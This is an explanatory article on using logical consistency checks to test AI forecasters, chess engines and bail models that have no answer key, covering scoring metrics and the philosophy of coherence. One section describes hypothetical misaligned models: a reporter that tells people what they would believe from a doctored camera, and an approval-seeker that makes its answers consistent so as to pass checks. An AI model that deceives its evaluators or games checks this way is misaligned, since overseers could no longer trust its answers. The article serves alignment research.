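# Logical consistency checks as a test of superhuman models without ground truth

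## What are consistency checks, and when is there no answer key?

A consistency check tests an AI model on questions whose answers nobody can look up. The tester asks the model several logically related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. Researchers have run such checks on chess engines, language models that forecast events, and models that make legal judgements. They do this partly because future systems may have better judgement than anyone available to grade them.

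*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates the idea with football. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Nobody knows the right figures, but a team cannot win the cup without surviving the group stage, so the second probability must be at least as large as the first. At least one of the forecasts must therefore be wrong. Someone who knows only the tournament's format can tell this, but not which forecast is wrong.

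Argentina has since lost the final 1–0 to Spain on a goal in the 106th minute, as PBS News reported in *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). This result does not settle what probability the model should have given beforehand. A team with a 50% chance of the title misses it half the time and a team with a 10% chance misses it nine times in ten, so one defeat is compatible with either number. The contradiction, however, was visible before the first match.

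### Hard questions that a machine can check

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone knows it. Even an extremely hard question can have a ground truth that people can confirm once somebody proposes an answer. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's models. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs so that a computer can verify every step.

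Hardly anyone can read the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the ordinary written version, which Alpöge has not published, is 60,000 pages long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

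Yet it took about a day to establish that the proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how this was done. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem his code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, some of them by third parties and in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Machines did all of this work except the vetting, which required a mathematician's judgement about what the hypothesis means but covered only a short statement.

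Much of the mathematics produced by AI comes without such a certificate. OpenAI posted 722 papers in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The post warns that AI-written Lean code needs its own tests before it counts as strong evidence. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate. Nobody has yet checked the papers without Lean code in this way, but the method for doing so exists.

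### Questions with no usable check

For other questions there is nothing comparable to run, and the reasons differ from one field to the next.

The ground truth for a long-range forecast comes too late to help with the decision. A government that asks a model how likely a war is by 2040 wants to act on the answer today. By 2040 it will know whether a war happened but, as with Argentina, that single outcome will be little evidence of whether the probability was a good one. Evaluators can usefully compare many past forecasts with what happened, but they still can't judge a particular new forecast this way.

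Chess engines present a different difficulty. We know from their wins that the best ones play far better than people, but we cannot easily judge a single move. Every chess position has a true value under best play (a win, a draw or a loss) because the game is finite, but nobody knows that value outside endgames with a handful of pieces. A grandmaster who thinks an engine's move is a mistake is more likely to be wrong than the engine. A stronger engine can be used to check a weaker one, but there is no stronger engine to check the best one. Fluri and colleagues aim their method at this last case, in which no proxy for the truth is better than the model under test.

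Legal and moral judgements can also lack an answer key. When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released, so only decisions to grant bail can be checked against what happened. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about which decision is right, for instance because they weigh fairness between groups of defendants differently. Some people doubt that moral questions have correct answers.

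That doubt matters for the method because Fluri and colleagues assume that a ground truth exists but is unknown. The method probably needs only a weaker assumption, that every acceptable set of answers obeys the check's rule, even if no one set is the only correct one. For example, someone undecided about whether a defendant should get bail can still be sure that adding a felony to the defendant's record should not turn a refusal into a release. On contested questions, a check is therefore only as good as the agreement on its rule, and some moral rules will be nearly as contested as the verdicts they are supposed to test.

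### The form of a check

The definition that Fluri and colleagues give is short. Let f be a model that returns the answer f(x) to an input x, and let y be the ground truth for x, which nobody knows. A consistency check consists of a relation P among inputs and a relation Q among answers. People must be able to verify both, and the tester must choose them so that whenever P holds among some inputs, Q holds among the corresponding true answers. The model is consistent with respect to the check if, for all inputs,

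P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A violation is a set of model answers for which Q does not hold even though P holds among the questions. The true answers y₁, y₂ and so on do satisfy Q, so at least one of the model's answers is false. We can conclude this without knowing the true answers.

In the football case, P is the relation "the first event cannot happen without the second", and Q is "the first probability is no greater than the second". The model's answers were 0.5 and 0.4, and 0.5 is greater than 0.4. The same form fits the other fields that Fluri and colleagues study:

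| Inputs | Relation P | Relation Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two chess positions without pawns or castling | The second is the first with the board rotated | Both positions have the same value |
| The 100-metre world record in two different years | The second year is later | The second time is no slower |
| Two bail cases | The second adds a felony to the same defendant's record | Release is no more likely in the second |

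The top row is an example of invariance, the simplest type of rule, under which a change that doesn't affect the truth shouldn't affect the answer. The usual version for language models is to ask one question in several framings, meaning different ways of putting the question or its logical counterpart, such as paraphrases or negations. Paraphrases should get the same answer, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%.

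Fluri and colleagues mostly keep to rules that hold without exception. The choice costs them something, since looser rules would turn up more suspicious cases for a person to look through, but it means that every violation they find is a real error. (How large a gap between two numbers has to be before it counts is a separate decision, which falls to whoever designs the scoring.)

Like the Riemann proof, a consistency check replaces a judgement that is too hard for people with a manageable one. Experts vetted a short statement of the Riemann result and left 17 million lines to machines. With a consistency check, a person judges whether two questions stand in a certain relation, without having to judge the answers. The result is much weaker, however, because a consistency check can show that a model is wrong but can't certify that it is right, as Lean does for a proof.

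Software engineers have long tested programs without an answer key. For example, a tester may have no independent way to find the sine of 1.234 to fifteen decimal places, but knows that the sine of x equals the sine of π − x, and can run a sine program on both numbers and compare the results. In this method, called metamorphic testing, engineers run a program several times on related inputs and check whether a known relation holds among the outputs. Fluri and colleagues present their checks as an instance of it. Other researchers had already used the technique in machine learning, chiefly to see whether a model's output stays the same when someone alters the input without altering its meaning, and one earlier project had tested simpler models on legal decisions much like the bail cases. The right answers in that earlier work were expensive to obtain, whereas Fluri and colleagues apply the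 technique to questions whose right answers nobody can obtain.

### What training from human feedback rewards

Testing a language model is less simple than testing a program that computes sines, because a large part of the model's training depends on what people think of its answers.

In training from human feedback, people called raters grade a model's answers or pick the better of two. People are slow and training needs a great many grades, so developers commonly train a second model on the raters' judgements to predict how they would grade new answers. The developers then adjust the first model, in many small steps, towards answers with higher predicted grades. The truth of an answer affects this process only through the raters, so training reinforces answers that raters believe are true, including false ones.

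If raters judged every training question correctly, two quite different models would earn the same grades. A goodness-tracker gives the answer that is true or good as far as it can tell, regardless of what raters would approve. An approval-predictor considers each question separately and gives the answer it expects raters to approve. When raters are right, these are the same answer. The two models give different answers only on questions where raters err or cannot tell which answer is right, and those questions have no answer key.

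*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the fullest early account of this problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each plan it might carry out, and people choose among plans by watching the predicted video. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a doctored camera still shows it in place. To predict the doctored video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. So its developers add a component, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple scenarios where people can be confident of the answer.

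Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts the system's information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. In the simple scenarios the person's conclusion is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. When the camera has been doctored, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel even some of the training scenarios, the human simulator gets the lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

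Christiano had earlier called the pair the intended and the instrumental model. It is an open question which one training would find. Optimistically, answering as well as one can may be simple and natural to learn. But a capable system may already need to predict people for other purposes, in which case it could imitate their answers with machinery it already has, but would have to build new machinery to translate its own picture of the world into human language.

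The word "instrumental" also covered two kinds of model that behave differently under consistency checks. Christiano used it for a model that predicts what a person would say, and more broadly for any model that answers well only because good answers reduce its loss. The broader use includes the approval-seeker, a model that chooses its answers to win approval and will make them consistent if raters check for consistency. An approval-predictor handles each question on its own, whereas an approval-seeker could take into account what it has said before or what it expects a rater to ask next.

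There is some reason to expect an approval-predictor to contradict itself, because people can judge the same matter differently when it is worded differently, and a model that predicts their verdict on each wording separately might reproduce the inconsistency. But a capable approval-seeker might avoid contradictions and so pass the same checks as a goodness-tracker. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might detect models that lie, on the assumption that consistent answers are easier to give when they are true. That assumption is plausible for a person under cross-examination, but much less clear for a system that can work out in advance which answers a rater will compare.

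## What does a contradiction prove, and what does a clean pass leave open?

Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.5 and, in a separate conversation, gives 0.6 to A not happening. The two probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so at least one is wrong. Lowering either one by 0.1, or each by 0.05, would remove the contradiction. Both could also be badly wrong, since the correct probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1. The two answers alone don't show which correction is right.

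The size of the contradiction does set a minimum error. Under the laws of probability, if A has probability p, not-A has probability 1 − p. If both of the model's numbers were less than 0.05 away from those values, their sum would be less than 0.1 away from 1. The sum is exactly 0.1 away, so at least one of the numbers is off by 0.05 or more, whatever p is.

This reasoning assumes that the right probabilities are coherent. A sceptic might question this, because nobody can say what they are and no single outcome could refute either 0.5 or 0.6. Philosophers and statisticians have two main answers, one about betting and one about accuracy.

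### Betting against incoherent probabilities

A Dutch book is a set of bets on which one side loses money whatever happens. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in the 1920s, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it. In their argument, someone who gives A a probability of 0.5 should regard 50 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, and should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it. The model above should therefore pay 50 cents for a ticket on A and 60 cents for a ticket on not-A. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so the model spends $1.10 to get back $1.

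The forecasts about Argentina, 50% for winning the cup and 40% for surviving the group stage, work the same way. A bettor could sell the model a ticket on the cup for 50 cents, buy a ticket on the group stage from it for 40 cents, and keep the 10-cent difference. If Argentina won the cup, the two payouts would cancel out, and if it went out in the group stage, neither ticket would pay, so the bettor would keep the 10 cents either way. Argentina survived the group stage and lost the final, so the bettor would have made $1.10.

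According to the Dutch book theorem, someone can construct bets like these against any set of prices that breaks the laws of probability. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets at prices obeying those laws guarantees a loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out several objections to these arguments. An incoherent agent can refuse to bet. A bookmaker could also take the opposite side of every bet and give the agent a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". So the danger of losing money can't be what is wrong with incoherence.

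Many philosophers think, as Ramsey seems to have done, that the loss is only a symptom, and that the real fault is to value one thing at two different prices. The model would pay 50 cents for a ticket on A. But it could get the same payoff by selling a ticket on not-A for 60 cents and setting aside a dollar to cover it, at a net cost of 40 cents. It therefore prices the same payoff at both 50 and 40 cents, depending on the description. This version of the argument still assumes that probabilities guide choices in a particular way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes only that incoherence is a defect in how an agent evaluates its options. That is enough to matter to people who use a model's forecasts to make decisions. (The guaranteed profit can also serve as a score for the violation, called the arbitrage metric.)

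### A better forecast whatever happens

The answer about accuracy uses squared error instead of bets. A forecast's squared error is the square of the gap between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of these squared errors. De Finetti found that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whichever events happen.

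For 0.5 and 0.6, the nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.55:

| | Error of 0.5 and 0.6 | Error of 0.45 and 0.55 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.005 |
| A does not happen | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.005 |

The reason is geometric. With the probability of A on one axis and the probability of not-A on the other, the coherent pairs form a straight line between (1, 0), where A happens, and (0, 1), where it doesn't. A forecast's total squared error is its squared distance from the point for the actual outcome. The model's forecast lies off the line, and the closest point on the line is (0.45, 0.55). The shortest path to that point meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem, the model's squared distance from either outcome equals the squared distance of (0.45, 0.55) from that outcome plus the squared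 length of the path, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

Much the same argument works in higher dimensions, with more events. Each possible outcome is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these points, which fill a solid shape with the outcomes at its corners. An incoherent forecast lies outside the shape, and the nearest point of the shape is closer to every corner than the forecast is. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) builds on this to measure how incoherent a forecast is by its distance from the nearest coherent one. For the Argentina forecasts, the nearest coherent pair gives 0.45 to both events. Its guaranteed gain is again 0.005, but the actual gain after the defeat in the final would have been much larger, with a total error of 0.505 against the model's 0.61.

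Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the result for every proper scoring rule, which is roughly one where forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they really hold. They also proved that no rival does at least as well as a coherent forecast in every outcome. Squared error is proper, but absolute error (the gap without squaring) is not. As Predd and colleagues calculate, someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects an absolute error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6, but only 0.47 from reporting 0.65. Under absolute error, the guaranteed gain in the worked example disappears, because both pairs score 1.1 if A happens and 0.9 if it does not.

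Even under squared error the gain is small, and it is only a gain over the model's own forecast. Suppose A happens and a second model had given 0.95 to A and 0.15 to not-A. These numbers also add up to 1.1, but their total squared error is only 0.025. A third model that had coherently given 0.5 to each would have an error of 0.5, twenty times as large. A contradiction therefore shows that a model could have done better, but it is not by itself a reason to switch to another model that has none. Only measurement can show whether consistent models tend to be more accurate.

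### What a clean pass leaves open

A pass covers only the questions the testers tried. Fluri and colleagues note that for most rules it is hard to prove that a model is consistent on all inputs, and they are unsure whether testers can efficiently find even the important violations. Even if a model passed every check anyone ran, its answers could still be worthless.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 50% to every question. It passes the negation check, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, and the paraphrase check, because its answer never changes. It satisfies seven of the paper's ten rules and fails the other three. For instance, it gives 50% to B, 50% to C if B happens, and 50% to B and C both happening, although the first two answers imply that the third should be 25%. It would also fail a check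 on any list of more than two rival possibilities, since it would give each of the 48 teams in the World Cup a 50% chance of winning.

Paleka and colleagues expect that a model without a consistent picture of the world will have difficulty passing many different checks. That is plausible, but a consistent picture can still be wrong. For example, a program could list every way the World Cup might unfold, assign them random probabilities that add up to 1, and calculate all its other forecasts from those. It would pass every check on the tournament without using any information about football.

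Philosophers have long discussed this problem in connection with the coherence theory of justification, which holds that a belief is justified by fitting together with a person's other beliefs, not by resting on a foundation of beliefs that are certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two traditional objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is only a relation among beliefs, so it is unclear why it should be evidence about the world outside them. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it. For example, a detailed but false account of the World Cup final, in which Argentina wins, can be as coherent as the true one.

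In this debate, "coherence" usually means that beliefs support one another, which requires more than obeying the laws of probability. The objections therefore apply even more strongly to consistency checks, most of which only look for contradictions.

The best reply comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 compared beliefs to relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose one of ten people committed a burglary, and each is equally likely to have done it. Each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent people at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it rises from 10% to 30%. A second witness naming him raises it to 62%, and a third to 86%. Mistaken witnesses would rarely name the same innocent person, so agreement among witnesses is evidence that they are right.

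For this to work, each witness must be somewhat credible on their own. If the witnesses were only guessing, they would name the culprit 10% of the time, and the probability that John did it would stay at 10% however many of them named him. Erik Olsson, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, proved that agreement among independent witnesses cannot create credibility from nothing, at least on the standard definition of independence. The philosopher Laurence BonJour had argued in 1985 that it could. The witnesses also have to be independent. If the second and third just repeated what the first had told them, the probability would stay at 30%.

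Even when witnesses are independent and credible, how well their statements fit together is not, in general, a reliable guide to truth. Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no informative measure of fit guarantees that the better-fitting set of statements is more likely to be true, even with the witnesses' reliability held fixed. Some philosophers dispute the assumptions of these proofs, and in computer simulations the better-fitting set was usually, though not always, more probable.

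A single model's answers aren't independent, because they come from the same parameters and training data. One mistake learned in training can affect all of them, so three consistent answers may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Consistency is still evidence of accuracy if mistaken models tend to contradict themselves, as people who invent a story often do under cross-examination. But a pass is no evidence either way if a mistaken model would pass the check as easily as an accurate one.

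Evaluators also need a reason from outside the checks to trust a model's forecasts, such as a good record on past ones. Consistency can then extend some of that trust to questions without known answers. For example, if they have good reason to trust a model's 20% forecast for a war by 2030, they can conclude that the chance of a war by 2040 is at least 20%. But any forecast from 20% to 100% for 2040 would pass the check.

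### Reasoners with limited computing power

Some philosophers who reject the coherence theory still hold that incoherent beliefs are not justified, a condition stated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*. Taken strictly, this condition would rule out many sensible beliefs.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate the difficulty with the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who has not calculated the digit might sensibly give a 10% probability that it is a 7. But if it is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require a probability of 100%. If it is some other digit, they require 0%. Either way, 10% is incoherent. By the same standard, a mathematician in the 1980s who gave a 90% probability to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s,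 was also incoherent.

A bookmaker who had calculated the digit could make a sure profit from the person who said 10%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that only a reasoner who knew every logical truth could avoid all such guaranteed losses, known as Dutch books. No person or computer can know every logical truth, so it seems unfair to hold every small violation against a model.

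Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices that change daily, and require that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They prove that an algorithm can meet this standard and that its probabilities become coherent in the limit. It also learns to assign a probability of about 10% to statements like the one about π when it has no efficient way to predict the digits. But the algorithm is impractical, as they acknowledge, and may take extremely long to reach good probabilities. Testers therefore can't get a usable figure from it for how much incoherence to forgive in a real model.

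Their discussion does suggest a practical distinction between contradictions that are hard to notice and those that are easy. Running a program on the number 7 might take years, but anyone can see that it can't return both 0 and 1. A good reasoner will therefore give those two outcomes probabilities that add up to no more than 1 long before the program finishes. Consistency checks mostly look for contradictions that are easy to notice, since Fluri and colleagues require that people can verify how the questions are related. A chess engine can't calculate the true value of most positions, but it can still give a position without pawns or castling the same value as its rotated copy.

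Some inconsistency is still excusable. The relation between two questions is easy to see when they are side by side, but a model answers one question without access to the questions that will follow, and it could not check its answer against every question that might. Randomness in how models produce answers adds further small discrepancies. Paleka and colleagues would not discard an election model because it gave a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another, so they score violations by degree.

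At least one of the model's two answers, 0.5 and 0.6, is off by 0.05 or more, whether we compare them with the actual outcome, with an ideal reasoner's forecasts, or with the best coherent estimate that anyone could have made in the time available. This is because the two correct values add up to 1 in each case, while the model's add up to 1.1. For the election model, the same reasoning shows only that one of its answers is off by at least one percentage point, which will rarely matter.

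A violation also shows that the model's answer depends on the wording of the question, which can change a close decision. Suppose a government will evacuate a town if the chance of a volcanic eruption is above 45%. If officials ask the model for the chance of an eruption, it gives 50% and they evacuate the town. If they ask for the chance of no eruption, it gives 60%, which implies a 40% chance of an eruption, and everyone stays. The evidence about the volcano is the same in both cases. Officials who discover this have good reason not to base the decision on a single answer, even if no model could have avoided the contradiction.

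## How are the checks built and scored?

The officials in the volcano example could find the contradiction with two questions. Other rules relate three or four questions, or apply to things other than probabilities, such as chess positions.

### Rules for forecasts and chess positions

In the table, p(A) is the probability a model assigns to A, and p(B if A) is the probability it assigns to B given that A happens. The rules on change over time and symmetry come from Fluri and colleagues. The others are among the ten that Paleka and colleagues use.

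| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not-A) = 1 | A: women hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. Not-A: they hold half or fewer |
| Paraphrase | Both versions get the same probability | "Will Cavendish bananas fall below half of world banana exports by 2035?" and "Will the Cavendish share of those exports drop under 50% by 2035?" |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | A: a disease infects more than 15 in 100,000 people within two weeks. B: it infects more than 10 in 100,000 |
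| And/or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B) | A: the US passes a law on AI in energy management before 2028. B: Canada adopts a national AI policy before 2028 |
| Conditional probability | p(A) × p(B if A) = p(A and B) | A: a party wins the US presidency. B: it wins the popular vote |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A if B) × p(B) + p(A if not-B) × p(not-B) | A: the space industry earns over $1 trillion in 2027. B: Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2026 |
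| Change over time | A running total never falls | The number of people who have climbed Mount Everest by 2028, by 2032 and by 2036 |
| Symmetry | Both positions have the same value | A chess position, and the same position with White and Black exchanged |

The and/or rule holds because p(A) + p(B) double-counts the cases where both events happen. If a model gives 30% to A, 40% to B and 15% to both, it must give 55% to at least one of them happening.

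Under the expected-evidence rule, a forecast must equal the average of the forecasts the model would make after learning whether another event happened, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a model in 2024 gave the space industry a 30% chance of passing $1 trillion if the Democrats won the House and a 10% chance if they didn't. If it also gave the Democrats a 50% chance of winning the House, its overall forecast for the industry would have to be 20% to satisfy the rule.

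The remaining four rules in Paleka and colleagues' set are variations on these. Two set upper and lower limits on "A and B" and "A or B", using only p(A) and p(B). Another splits "A or B" into A and the part of B that happens without A, and the last extends the conditional rule to three events. Limits are easier to satisfy than equations. If a model gives A and B 50% each, the limits allow any probability from 0% to 50% for "A and B". Once the model also gives a probability for B if A happens, the conditional rule allows only one value for "A and B".

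In chess, rotating the board does not change the value of a position without pawns or castling. Such positions are rare in games between masters, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 of them at random. Exchanging White and Black works as a check for any position. The researchers also used forced moves, because making the only legal move cannot change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, the engine they mainly tested, scores each position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so after a forced move the score should change sign but not size. Making the engine's recommended move should also leave the value almost unchanged, though the testers have to tolerate small differences because the result becomes a little less uncertain with every move.

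### Rules for value judgements

To test bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real defendants and made ten altered copies of each, five with a worse criminal record and five with a better one. They changed only one or two items in each copy, such as the number of earlier crimes or whether the current charge was a felony. If the model refused bail to the original defendant, it should also refuse bail to the copies with worse records.

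Earlier researchers had used similar records to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because one more past crime could hardly be a reason to release someone. It is conceivable, though unlikely, that beyond some point one more past crime goes with a lower chance of reoffending. A model that predicted this might be right, so the rule is safer for bail decisions than for predictions of reoffending.

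A model's preferences can also contradict each other by forming a circle, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone with such preferences can lose money, much as an incoherent bettor can. If they start with C, they will pay a little to exchange it for B, a little more to exchange B for A, and a little more to exchange A for C, which leaves them with what they started with and less money. Circular preferences are a relatively uncontroversial fault because the rule against them does not favour any particular ranking.

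To test for this, a tester asks the model to choose between the items in pairs. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) applies the test to AI judges that compare long answers to a question. If B beats both A and C, no choice between A and C can create a circle, so the paper classes such cases as untestable. It reports rates of circles from 4.7% to 15.3%. As a baseline, a judge that chose at random in all three comparisons would produce a circle in two of the eight possible sets of choices, or 25% of the time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies the same kind of test to moral values.

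### Generating the questions

A person can write a few dozen sets of related questions by hand, but thousands require automation. Paleka and colleagues used language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, for most of the work.

The base questions came from three sources. The forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold supplied 242 usable ones. GPT-4o and other models wrote 2,621 more from news articles published in July and August 2024, and the main tests used 1,000 of these. The third set covers topics from politics to sport and asks about events up to 2028. Each question has a title and a paragraph of resolution terms that specify exactly what will count as a yes.

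Newspapers mostly report things that happen, so the answers to questions written from articles tend to be yes. To correct for this, a model wrote variants about other companies or places. For example, it changed a question about whether Tesla would upgrade the software of 1.5 million cars in China into one about Ford in the United States.

GPT-4o then wrote the related questions, each of which was the negation of a base question, a paraphrase of one, or a combination of two. Some of these are awkward to phrase in ordinary English. For example, "Will A happen or will B happen?" sounds like a request to say which one will happen, so GPT-4o is instructed to ask whether either of two listed events will occur.

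Two filters followed, one of which removed odd combinations of events, such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lankan rice production. A model scored 2,000 possible combinations from 0 to 10 for whether anyone might have a reason to ask about the events together, and the team kept the 200 highest-scoring combinations for each check. This also makes the checks harder to pass by accident, because a model being tested can ignore the condition in "B if A" and still be right when the two events are unrelated.

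The other filter tested the logic. In one example from its instructions, the first statement is that at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the proposed consequence is that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. The filter should reject this pair because the consequence depends on the world's population in 2050, which the first statement doesn't give. The consequence would hold with today's population of 8 billion, but might not if the population fell below 6 billion.

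The forecasting model answered each question in a separate query, without seeing the related questions. Most models in the study answered 5,000 sets of questions, 500 for each of the ten rules.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a method that needs no new questions. Many forecasting events already come with a list of possible outcomes, and an AI judge searches the list for outcomes that exclude or imply one another. Most models did very well on these checks. However, a model that sees all the outcomes together can make its probabilities consistent as it writes them, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it would answer the same questions separately.

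### The arbitrage metric

To score the answers, Fluri and colleagues had used a different scale for each rule. For negation, they took the distance between the sum of the two probabilities and 1. For change over time, they used the rank correlation between the years and the forecasts, which depends only on the order of the values. If a model predicts that the 100-metre record will get slower between the first two of five dates and faster after that, the violation scores 0.05 out of 1, whether the impossible step is a hundredth of a second or half a second. This score is hard to compare with 0.05 on the negation check.

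Paleka and colleagues wanted one unit for every rule, and chose the arbitrage metric, the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model. With fixed prices it would not work, because the bettor could repeat a profitable trade forever and even the smallest contradiction would yield an unlimited sum. They therefore treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader whose prices move as people trade with it. A bettor who moves the price of A from p₀ to p receives

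- log p − log p₀ dollars if A happens, and
- log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) dollars if it does not,

with natural logarithms. One of these amounts is positive and the other negative, so on a single question the bettor always takes a risk. With contradictory prices on several questions, the bettor can combine trades so that the total is positive in every case.

Let a be the model's probability for A and b its probability for not-A. The bettor moves the price of A to some coherent value p, and the price of not-A to 1 − p. The total profit is then

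log(p/a) + log(p/(1 − b)) if A happens, and

log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + log((1 − p)/b) if it does not.

A higher p raises the profit if A happens and lowers it if A does not, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives the score:

V(a, b) = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a and b add up to 1, the expression in the outer brackets is 1 and the score is 0. The table shows two pairs of answers whose sums each differ from 1 by 0.10.

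| Answers to A and not-A | √(a(1 − b)) | √((1 − a)b) | Sum | Score | Bettor's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.447 | 0.548 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.449 and 0.551 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.939 | 0.033 | 0.972 | 0.057 | 0.966 and 0.034 |

If A is priced at 0.5 and not-A at 0.6, the bettor makes about one cent whether or not A happens. If A happens, they lose 10.6 cents on the price of A and gain 11.7 cents on the price of not-A. If A does not happen, they gain 9.6 cents on the price of A and lose 8.6 cents on the price of not-A.

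The contradiction between 0.89 and 0.01 scores more than five times as high as the one between 0.5 and 0.6 because it concerns an event that is nearly certain. One answer implies an 11% chance that A won't happen, and the other implies a 1% chance. An insurer relying on the model would charge eleven times as much for the same policy depending on which question it asked. With 0.5 and 0.6, the implied chances are 50% and 60%, so the premiums would differ by only a fifth. Both contradictions score 0.10 on Fluri and colleagues' scale.

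Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if it scores 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match a model that gives the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election. Answers of 50% and 51% score about 0.0001 and pass. The threshold is much stricter near 0% and 100%. A model that gives an event a 1% chance in one phrasing and 4% in another also scores 0.010 and fails. The share of failures therefore depends on the chosen threshold, and an average score can depend heavily on a few extreme answers.

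The same method works for the other rules. The conditional rule has a similar formula, which treats a bet on "B if A" as cancelled if A does not happen. The model that answers 50% to everything scores 0 on negation but 0.069 on this rule, nearly seven times the threshold. Most of the other formulas are too complicated to be useful, so a program gradually shifts the prices until they are coherent, keeping the profit equal in every possible outcome.

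*Revealed Rationality* (2026) expresses the metric as how much someone could be sure of improving the accuracy of the model's forecasts without knowing what will happen. This is the squared-error argument from the previous section with logarithms instead of squares. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses arbitrage profit to score a model's probabilities for different ranges of stock returns. It reports more incoherence where the logical relations among the forecasts are richer.

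### A metric based on sampling noise

Paleka and colleagues' second score, the frequentist metric, compares a contradiction with the random error that even a very good forecaster might make.

Imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world, who runs it 400 times and reports how often an event happens. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the reported figure will typically be off by 2.5 percentage points. If the forecaster makes separate estimates for the event and its negation, the sum will typically miss 100% by 3.5 points, and about 99 times out of 100 it will miss by no more than 9 points. A bigger gap is therefore hard to explain as sampling noise. For negation, the score is

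v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

and a set fails if v is above 0.129. (The 0.001 prevents division by zero.) Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 just pass, with 0.128. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 fail with 0.143, and 0.89 and 0.01 fail with 0.303, so this metric also treats the second contradiction as the worse one but by a smaller factor.

Paleka and colleagues chose the figure of 400 runs so that the two metrics would have similar thresholds. The figure does not measure any real model's noise, and they left it to others to estimate how noisy a particular model is.

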